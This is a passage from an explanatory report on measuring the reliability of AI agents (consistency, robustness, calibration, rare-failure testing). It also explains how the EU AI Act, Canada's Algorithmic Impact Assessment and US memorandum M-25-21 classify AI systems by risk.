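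**Ease of scoring** affects which tasks a test includes. A program can check code by running it, but judging a difficult conversation requires people, who are slow and expensive and may disagree. Prunty and colleagues had to drop some datasets because a computer could not score the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because software can check those answers. Models have thus often had the most practice on the tasks that are easiest to test, so an average over available benchmarks probably overstates how good AI is at other tasks.

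METR's November update included some tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that AI's weakness at judgement is at least partly real, though neither task involved judging a person, and the first result depended on the opinions of one organisation's staff.

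Tests of social ability are even scarcer. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that the OECD acknowledged having little benchmark data on social reasoning. The OECD's level 2 rating for social interaction is therefore less certain than its ratings for abilities with more evidence. The rating also combines understanding people with having a body and an identity. Some of AI's apparent immaturity in social tasks seems to come from poor measurement.

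Better measurement could also lower AI's scores. El-Tawil and colleagues' audio model scored lower when they compared its output with speakers' own ratings instead of observers' ratings. The observers had not agreed with the speakers either, so the recordings may have contained too little information for anyone to judge correctly.

A fairer test would give people and models the same unscripted recordings and score both against what the speakers said they had felt. If only the models did badly, the problem would be with the models. If both did badly, the problem would more likely be the recordings or the speakers' reports, and an employer would have no good reason to give the job to people or models.

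## Measuring how dependably a system performs

Two AI agents can have the same 90% success rate but fail in different ways, like the insurer's two programs described earlier. Suppose the first always fails on the same tenth of claims, while the second has a 10% chance of failing on any claim on each attempt. If the insurer runs each agent five times on every claim, the first succeeds all five times on 90% of claims, but the second does so on only about 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

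Researchers call the chance that all k attempts succeed *pass^k*. A related measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On this measure the agents' ranking reverses, because over five attempts the second agent scores 99.999% and the first still scores 90%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works, but it is misleading for an insurer that acts on the first answer.

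Real agents usually fall between these extremes. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a mid-range model on 32 test cases. The researchers chose this model partly because they expected it to be unstable. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another. The improvements and declines cancelled out, so they didn't show up in the averages.

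Comparing two systems also takes repeated runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, detecting a two-point difference in success rate takes about nine runs and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed because random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

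### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge equipment, and divided the reliability of AI agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

*Consistency* is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The main measure looks only at success and failure:

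outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The insurer's first agent therefore scores 1.0. The second has a p of 0.9 on every claim, so it scores 0.8², or 0.64.

With only five runs per claim, the second agent would score about 0.71 on average, because many claims would pass all five runs by luck and look perfectly consistent. By contrast, the consistency figures in an early draft of the study were too low because a mistake in the formula gave a score of zero to every task without identical results, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

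Other consistency measures cover the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses. An agent that costs fifty times as much on one run as on the next is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed. Consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time. An agent that always fails is also consistent, so evaluators have to consider accuracy alongside consistency.

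*Robustness* is how well accuracy holds up when conditions change. It is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording requests lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness to rewording is 0.9. The study also tested robustness to tools that stopped working and data that arrived in a different format.

*Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. *Safety*, in the narrow sense used here, depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm that could do:

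safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The maximum severity is 1, so an agent that caused the most serious kind of harm in one task out of 50 would still score 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters. The safety score has the same problem, so a buyer should also ask for the list of serious violations.

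### Results for 15 models

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark that require web searches, reading files and reasoning in several steps. It also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, and excluded the other 24 because they contained errors.

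Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the models' randomness to its minimum, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows that the share of GAIA tasks they got right rose from 52.5% to 76.2%, which halved the failure rate. Overall reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82, and consistency from 0.72 to 0.76.

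| | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Clear improvement | Calibration, and how often agents broke rules |
| Already high for most models | Coping with failed tools and changed data formats |
| Large differences between models | Coping with reworded instructions |
| Little or uneven improvement | Succeeding consistently, and telling right answers from wrong ones |

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied their order. The most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

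The scoring partly explains the gap between accuracy and reliability. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and averaged at least 0.84 for every model, so the total had limited room to rise. The study also used only one software set-up per benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. But the separate scores also show weak progress on consistency, so averaging doesn't fully explain it.

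Consistency also differed by type of task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. The airline tasks allow a limited set of actions, whereas a GAIA question can require an agent to look anywhere on the web. Neither benchmark tests face recognition or the assessment of job applicants, so the study can't show whether AI is more reliable at perception than at judging people.

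No comparable results exist yet for the newest models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As of 25 November 2026, the most recent models on Princeton University's tracker were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither of those two was more reliable than its predecessor on GAIA. The newest models may be more reliable, but their higher capability scores are not evidence of that.

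### When stated confidence is useful

To measure *calibration error*, testers sort answers into groups with similar stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

*Discrimination* is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Testers pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, usually counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

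Suppose two programs each read 1,000 claim forms and get 900 right. The first assigns 90% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 40% confidence to its answers on 200 forms and gets 80 of them wrong. It assigns 70% confidence to its answers on the other 800 and gets 20 of them wrong. A clerk has time to check 200 forms.

| | Same confidence every time | Varying confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.26 |
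| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Errors among the 200 forms the clerk checks | About 20 | 80 |

The first program is perfectly calibrated, but using its confidence to choose forms is no better than choosing at random. The second understates its accuracy throughout, but its confidence helps the clerk find four in five errors. Whether confidence can be used to choose cases for human review therefore depends on discrimination, while calibration matters when someone needs to know the actual risk of error. The cut-off for review also depends on how serious mistakes are and how much time reviewers have.

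Poor calibration is the easier of the two problems to fix. If past records show that the second program is right 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 40%, and 97.5% of the time when it is 70%, the insurer can replace the stated figures with the observed rates. This would not help with the first program, because it gives every answer the same confidence figure.

Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, the *Brier score*, as their overall score for predictability. They subtract the average squared gap between confidence and outcome from 1, so higher is better. The program with constant confidence scores 0.91, while the more useful one scores only 0.86. After the insurer corrects the more useful program's confidence figures, its score rises to 0.93. Anyone choosing a system for selective review should therefore look at discrimination separately.

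Current agents do poorly on this measure. Their discrimination scores on Princeton University's tracker, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.54 to 0.75. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These figures come from asking agents to rate themselves. Other methods, such as having a second model review the agent's work, might do better but would cost more.

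### Uneven knowledge

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains mathematically why a system can answer one question perfectly and fail on another that looks almost the same. The paper compares a system's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The system fills in the spans between them, and it is less reliable where the spans are long.

If half of a bridge's spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average length of the span under their feet is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. Someone who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the 5-metre average but reject it after walking across.

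In the full model, the things a system knows are scattered at random along a line of possible tasks. A randomly chosen task falls in a gap between them that is, on average, twice as long as the average gap. The system's expected squared error is therefore also twice what it would be in a gap of average length.

Adding knowledge reduces the errors but not the unevenness. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. This could explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

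Seeing a system's gaps is useful even when the system itself is no better. Suppose a system is just good enough that someone who relies on it for everything breaks even. By Gans's formula, someone who could see its uncertainty on each task and used it only where worthwhile would get about 34% of the benefit of a flawless system. Real confidence scores would provide less benefit because they show the gaps imperfectly.

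The doubling depends on users' tasks being spread evenly. If most people ask common questions, which the training data covers densely, they will meet fewer gaps than the model predicts. An insurer that uses an agent for unusual claims could meet more. Gans did not fit the model to test results, so the model shows how averages can mislead but not how much they mislead for any actual product.

### How much testing a strong claim needs

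Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total.

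Perfect benchmark scores are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent solved all 39 tasks in a test of reproducing published research from its code. An agent with a failure rate of about 7% could still get that result.

Some industries need far stronger guarantees. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft, so engineers also analyse how parts can fail and what would happen if they did.

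The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Running 30 claims 100 times each gives 3,000 runs but reveals little about a 31st claim. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) point out in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* that tests before release cover only a limited sample of the situations a system will meet.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a new prompt or tool, like a new model, can make earlier evidence out of date. They also warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If two agents each fail on 1% of claims independently, both fail on one claim in 10,000. If they make the same mistakes, both fail on one in 100, and having the second check the first catches no errors.

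These requirements are easiest to meet for perception tasks. NIST could run more than a billion face comparisons because it already knew who was in the photographs. In a judgement task such as content moderation, testers first have to agree on what counts as a failure, and they could disagree about every one of 3,000 trials. For social prediction, testers have to wait for the outcome of each trial, which takes two years for a typical reoffending score. Some forecasts will certainly be wrong, so testers can estimate the error rate but can't expect a set of trials without errors.

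### Whether better models make these measures unnecessary

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, which is a reason to measure reliability separately. Such measures might become redundant as models improve, because a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would happen at perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it.

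For consistency, the objection is stronger than that reply suggests. An agent's outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², where a is its overall accuracy. This minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy, which is the score of the insurer's second agent, and 0.96 at 99%. On Princeton University's tracker, the four agents with the highest average accuracy also have the four highest average scores for outcome consistency.

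Nadgir and colleagues examined the question in agents that were already very accurate. They ran five agents, using models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each on the research tasks. The average success rate was 93%, and the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the agents' average stated confidence was only 32.1%, and no agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. Agents that met more error messages reported lower confidence, although those messages were unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

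The finding on discrimination is rough because there were few failures to detect. Several of the researchers also worked on the original study. Still, the results suggest that when accuracy is high, consistency is less informative but the other measures remain useful. An agent that handles 10,000 claims a day with 99% accuracy gets 100 wrong each day. The insurer needs to know whether it can find those errors, and whether they are misfiled letters or payments to the wrong person.

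### More autonomy, stricter requirements

Rabanser and colleagues propose that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A programmer who reviews a coding assistant's suggestions can discard the bad ones, which helps explain why such assistants spread despite their mistakes. When an agent issues refunds by itself, nobody checks its decisions before they take effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

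This is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that the reviewer catches the errors. Automation bias makes that less likely, and if an agent can't flag doubtful answers, the reviewer has to check all of them. The reliability an agent needs also depends on more than its autonomy. An agent that sorts holiday photographs unsupervised doesn't need to be as reliable as one that advises a doctor, because its mistakes are easier to undo.

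Some of these ideas already appear in industry guidance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs and many of the same measures, and it reports each score separately so that readers can see bad results that an average could hide. It also calls for setting minimum acceptable scores before testing begins, which makes it harder for a company to lower the standard after seeing its agent's results.

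## How the EU AI Act sorts systems by risk

The EU AI Act sorts systems into four risk levels. The provider determines a system's level before anyone has to measure how reliable the system is, by answering a series of questions, mostly about what the system is for. National regulators can overrule the provider's classification.

| Level | What it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Nine banned practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour | Nobody may sell or use AI for them |
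| High risk | Some parts of regulated products, and the uses listed in an annex to the Act | Requirements on accuracy, documentation, human oversight and other matters |
| Limited risk | Systems that could mislead people, such as image generators | Duties to be open about the use of AI, for instance by marking generated images |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | Almost nothing |

The levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews and assesses job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.

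The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, is the most detailed guidance on the high-risk class. The original deadline was 2 February, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by late November. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

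### Is it an AI system, and what is it for?

The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The formula that matched COMPAS, for example, used only age and previous convictions, with weights that software learned from data. If officials had chosen the weights themselves, a similar formula might fall outside the Act, even though its scores could lead courts to jail the same people.

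The next step is to determine the system's intended purpose. The Commission does not treat a disclaimer in the small print as decisive. If a provider's terms of service forbid use in hiring but its sales video shows a manager using the system to shortlist candidates, the system is high-risk. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of its intended purpose. This matters for language models because customers can use the same one for almost any task.

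Customers can also change a system's risk class by changing what it is used for. An employer that buys a model sold only for drafting emails and sets it up to rank job applicants takes on the provider's legal duties. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation and explain the system's known weaknesses, unless it had clearly stated that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

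### Is the practice banned?

The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine prohibited practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
- collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions at work or in education
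- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live remote face identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Most of these bans have limits, and a system just outside one is usually classed as high-risk. The ban on crime prediction covers forecasts based solely on profiling or personality traits, so a reoffending score that also uses other evidence is high-risk. Police can search a recording of a football crowd under the high-risk rules, but they may search the same crowd live only to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in certain serious crimes.

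The AI Act's newest ban is unusual because it can depend on how well a system works. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban when it amended the Act in July. An image generator built for innocent purposes is still banned if producing the forbidden images is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent it. One generator can therefore be banned while another with the same purpose is allowed because it has better filters.

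### Is it part of a regulated product?

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

Whether software counts as a safety component under the AI Act depends on what would happen if it failed, not on how often it fails. In a lift, software that stops the doors closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that predicts which floor the lift should wait at is not, unless its failure could hurt somebody. The July amendment made this distinction clearer because Parliament and the Council found that the old definition left providers unsure whether it covered their systems and risked covering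 too many. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines treat the definition as specific to the AI Act, regardless of what "safety component" means in other product laws.

The amendment also removed most AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

### Is the use on the list?

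The other route is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas. The examples in the middle column come from the Commission. The right column applies the task types from earlier sections, which the Act does not use.

| Area | One of the listed uses | Main type of task |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely by their faces | Perception |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or water supply | Varies |
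| Education | Evaluating what students have learned | Judgement |
| Employment | Selecting job applicants | Judgement and social prediction |
| Essential services | Working out a person's credit score | Social prediction |
| Law enforcement | Assessing whether someone will reoffend | Social prediction |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum applications | Judgement |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges | Judgement |

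The Act's list of high-risk uses is based on where a mistake can do serious damage. It therefore includes both face recognition, which is among the most accurate kinds of AI, and reoffending scores, the best known of which was no more accurate than a two-variable formula. Perception systems can be high-risk even when they are very accurate.

A system in one of the eight areas must also have one of the listed uses to count as high-risk. A system that scores a person's credit is high-risk, but one that scores a company's credit is not, as long as it doesn't evaluate anyone's personal finances. When an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, it acts for itself and not for the police, so its system falls outside the law enforcement uses.

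Software intended for selecting job applicants is still high-risk if a recruiter approves every ranking by hand, because its purpose has not changed. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Commission does not accept that oversight as a reason to take a system out of the high-risk class.

### The four exemptions

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3). These exemptions do not apply to the product route. The Commission gives examples of each:

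- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group applied for.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as by flagging a contradiction in a written decision. Proposing a substantially different decision would not count.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's marks becoming inconsistent. A person must properly review the case before anything changes.
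- It prepares for an assessment, such as by giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions without analysing the claim.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Software goes beyond a procedural task if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", and beyond a preparatory one if it recommends a decision on a particular case, because in both cases its output could change the result.

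Splitting a product into harmless-looking parts does not exempt it. If several modules together influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, and a module loses any exemption it would have had alone. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A module can keep its exemption only if it is separable and its output does not shape the decision.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must write down their reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. A regulator can demand the written assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Since the July amendment, the database entry must still give the exemption claimed but no longer has to summarize the grounds for it. A journalist or rejected applicant who looks up the system therefore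 won't find the provider's reasons there.

### Does it profile people?

None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Processing counts as profiling only if it is automated, uses personal data and evaluates something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A customs system that uses a shipment's route, contents and payment method to estimate whether it breaks the rules is evaluating goods, so it is not profiling. Sorting people by age or height need not be profiling either, if the system draws no conclusions from the result.

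The rule narrows the exemptions considerably. Most software that judges people or predicts what they will do evaluates personal aspects, so it will be high-risk if its use is on the list, however small a part it plays in the decision.

### Two versions of a recruitment tool

Two tools that read job applications, both built on the same language model, show how the steps work together. One files each document in a fixed folder for CVs, cover letters, certificates or references. The other scores and ranks the applicants.

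| Question | Filing tool | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, it infers what each document is | Yes |
| What is it for? | Organising applications | Helping to choose whom to interview |
| Is the practice banned? | No | No |
| Is it part of an Annex I product? | No | No |
| Is the use listed in Annex III? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Does an exemption apply? | Yes, a narrow procedural task | No, it evaluates the applicants |
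| Does it profile people? | No, it identifies documents | Yes |
| Result | Not high-risk, but the provider must record its assessment and register the tool | High-risk |

The filing tool's classification follows from how the Commission treats school applications and visa files. In the visa example, software may scan papers, sort them into predefined folders and mark exact duplicates, as long as it doesn't hide documents, rank them in a way that evaluates them, or comment on anyone's credibility.

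Small changes would make the filing tool high-risk. If it sorted applications into folders named "strong" and "weak", it would be evaluating them. Flagging an incomplete form so the applicant can correct it could still be a procedural task, but removing the application without notice would not be. If the vendor connected the two tools so that the ranking tool used the folders to produce its scores, they would probably count as one high-risk system.

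Other designs are harder to classify. For example, a tool might move applicants without a driving licence to a separate folder. It sorts by a plain fact, but if recruiters never open that folder, the tool has in effect rejected everyone in it. The vendor may describe the product the same way whether or not recruiters open the folder.

A tool can also profile someone other than the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, software looks for recruitment decisions that depart from company policy. This could qualify as detecting patterns, but the software loses the exemption because it works partly by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling.

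### One ability, several classes

The Act classes remote identification of people as high-risk, but not verification, which only checks that a person is who they claim to be. An automated border gate performs verification when its software compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport chip. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, the Commission considers it remote identification, even though the traveller would notice no difference.

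The law is mainly concerned with searches that people take no active part in, even where their error rate is the same as that of other searches. This differs from NIST's distinction between one-to-one and one-to-many comparison. The Commission also excludes a camera at the entrance to a power plant that searches a database of everyone allowed inside. Although this is a one-to-many search, it is excluded because the people it scans present themselves at the door.

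Classification also depends on the type of data a system uses. Software that tracks a person through a station by comparing their face or gait with stored profiles counts as biometric identification, but software that tracks a red scarf does not, although the result could be much the same for someone who wears the scarf all day.

The EU AI Act bans some uses of emotion recognition and classes others as high-risk. The ban covers employees and students, except where a system is used for medical or safety reasons, in which case it is high-risk. A call centre, for example, may analyse its customers' voices for emotion but not its employees'. These rules apply to biometric data, which includes the rhythm of someone's typing but not the words they type. They don't cover an employer that guesses staff morale from the wording of emails, though the software could still be high-risk as a way of monitoring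 workers. The words people choose can reveal more about their feelings than their faces do, so accuracy does not explain this distinction.

### How many systems are caught

The Commission says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, but it gives no figure. Hogan Lovells expects the high-risk rules to affect far more organisations than either the bans or the rules on general-purpose models. The evidence that classification is difficult is stronger. The draft guidance on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages, and lawmakers had to rewrite the definition of a safety component before the rules for those systems began to apply.

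The EU database should eventually help, because it will include systems whose providers claim an exemption as well as high-risk ones. But it will miss any system whose provider wrongly concluded that its use was not on the high-risk list, because that provider won't register it.

### When the rules apply

The July amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It moved the main dates as follows.

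| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on generating intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the Council blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and then an extended one that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

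Politics also played a part in the changes, which ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* links to a wider debate about how to balance business competitiveness with public protection. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mostly provided more time. Civil society groups, by contrast, have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

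A high-risk system already on the market when its rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that has lawfully sold one copy before then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the end of 2030 as the deadline for AI in certain large EU databases.

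This arrangement saves businesses from redesigning old products, but it can also discourage them from making those products more reliable. A vendor that first sold a mediocre ranking tool in November 2027 could avoid the rules by leaving it unchanged, but a version rebuilt to make fewer mistakes would have to comply.

### Should performance affect the class?

The Act puts a ranking tool that consistently picks better employees than recruiters do in the same risk class as one that picks at random. This can seem unfair to a company that has spent years improving its product. It may also direct regulators' attention to the wrong tools. Suppose a filing tool handles 200,000 applications a year and loses a required certificate in 1% of them, and recruiters reject a tenth of those 2,000 applicants as unqualified. The filing tool has then denied 200 people a fair chance. A ranking tool that wrongly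 excludes 5% of 2,000 applicants denies 100 people a fair chance, yet only the ranking tool is high-risk.

The main argument for classifying AI systems by what is at stake, rather than by how well they perform, is that lawmakers have to set the class before anyone tests performance. The class determines who must produce evidence of accuracy, so it can't easily depend on that evidence. If good results could lower a system's class, providers would choose the tests, and results can depend heavily on the threshold or the wording of the prompt. Performance also varies with the setting. A hiring system that was accurate in the provider's tests may be less accurate on another employer's applicants, even though getting a job matters just as much to them.

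The Commission treats remote identification as high-risk both because errors can be discriminatory and because people who feel watched may stop attending protests or speaking freely. More accurate software would reduce the errors but could make people feel more watched, because it would make surveillance more effective.

These arguments justify classifying ranking tools and face searches by use. Performance can still influence the list, since the Commission reviews it every year and can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as overall protection doesn't fall.

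They are less convincing for the exemptions. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain when a system meets one of the four conditions, but it requires no separate assessment of that risk. The provider of the filing tool must explain why filing is a procedural task, but can do so without counting how many certificates the tool loses. Since the provider must write an assessment anyway, lawmakers could require the assessment to include an error rate from realistic use. That would give regulators a way to find the exempt systems that do the most damage, without changing the classes.

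## Other ways of sorting systems by risk

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. Other schemes start from a questionnaire score, the part AI plays in a decision, a patient's condition, the roads a car may use, or a model's test results. The starting point affects how much human involvement a system needs and whether evidence of performance can change its class.

### Canada's impact score

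Canadian federal departments must score automated systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies this requirement to systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. Departments complete a questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use, then publish the final results.

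The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, which carry up to 169 points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact, including how long it lasts and whether it is reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

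Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards such as audit trails and appeals. If the project earns at least 80% of those points, the department deducts 15% from the project's risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the human role.

| Level | Score | Human role in the decision |
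|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | The same |
| III: high | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | The same |

From Level II upwards, the department also needs a peer review by outside experts.

Suppose a project scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. It stays there with 61 points for safeguards, but a 62nd point takes it past the 80% mark, which cuts its risk score to 76.5 points, or 45%, and moves it down to Level II. A single point can therefore determine whether a person has to make the final decision. If the department later adds safeguards because the project's level requires them, the level does not fall unless the department completes a new assessment.

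The weighting can also understate serious consequences. A project with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need points from other areas to get beyond Level II. It would usually get some, because a system with grave effects on people tends to use sensitive data. But the seriousness of the decision alone cannot put a system in the upper half of the scale, as it can under the EU's list of high-risk uses.

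Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, this makes a poorly understood system look safer.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool used in Employment Insurance work shows how light the duties can be at Level I. The department must describe the system in plain language and explain the main factors behind a decision and, where appropriate, how to challenge it. The assessment lists no requirements for staff training, business continuity or approval to operate. On the current questionnaire, a project can be placed at Level I if it scores at most 42 of the 169 points, or 49 if it earns the deduction for safeguards. The rest of the published 20-page document gives the department's answers, so outsiders can challenge individual answers as well as the result.

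Accuracy affects the score only indirectly. The questionnaire covers expected performance, data quality and how well the system works for different groups, and the directive requires testing at every level. But Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had looked for the standard they needed to meet and "that wasn't developed", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A department can therefore complete the procedure without learning what error rate would be too high.

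### "High-impact" AI in the US government

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current rules for US federal agencies on using AI. The White House budget office, which Russell Vought directs, issued it as memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety, including access to jobs, credit and public services. It lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, forecasting reoffending and screening job applicants. Like the EU's list, this one includes perception tasks as well as judgement and prediction. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why a use doesn't meet the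 definition.

Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must test it under conditions that reflect its expected use and write an impact assessment. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, arrange human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback from users and the public.

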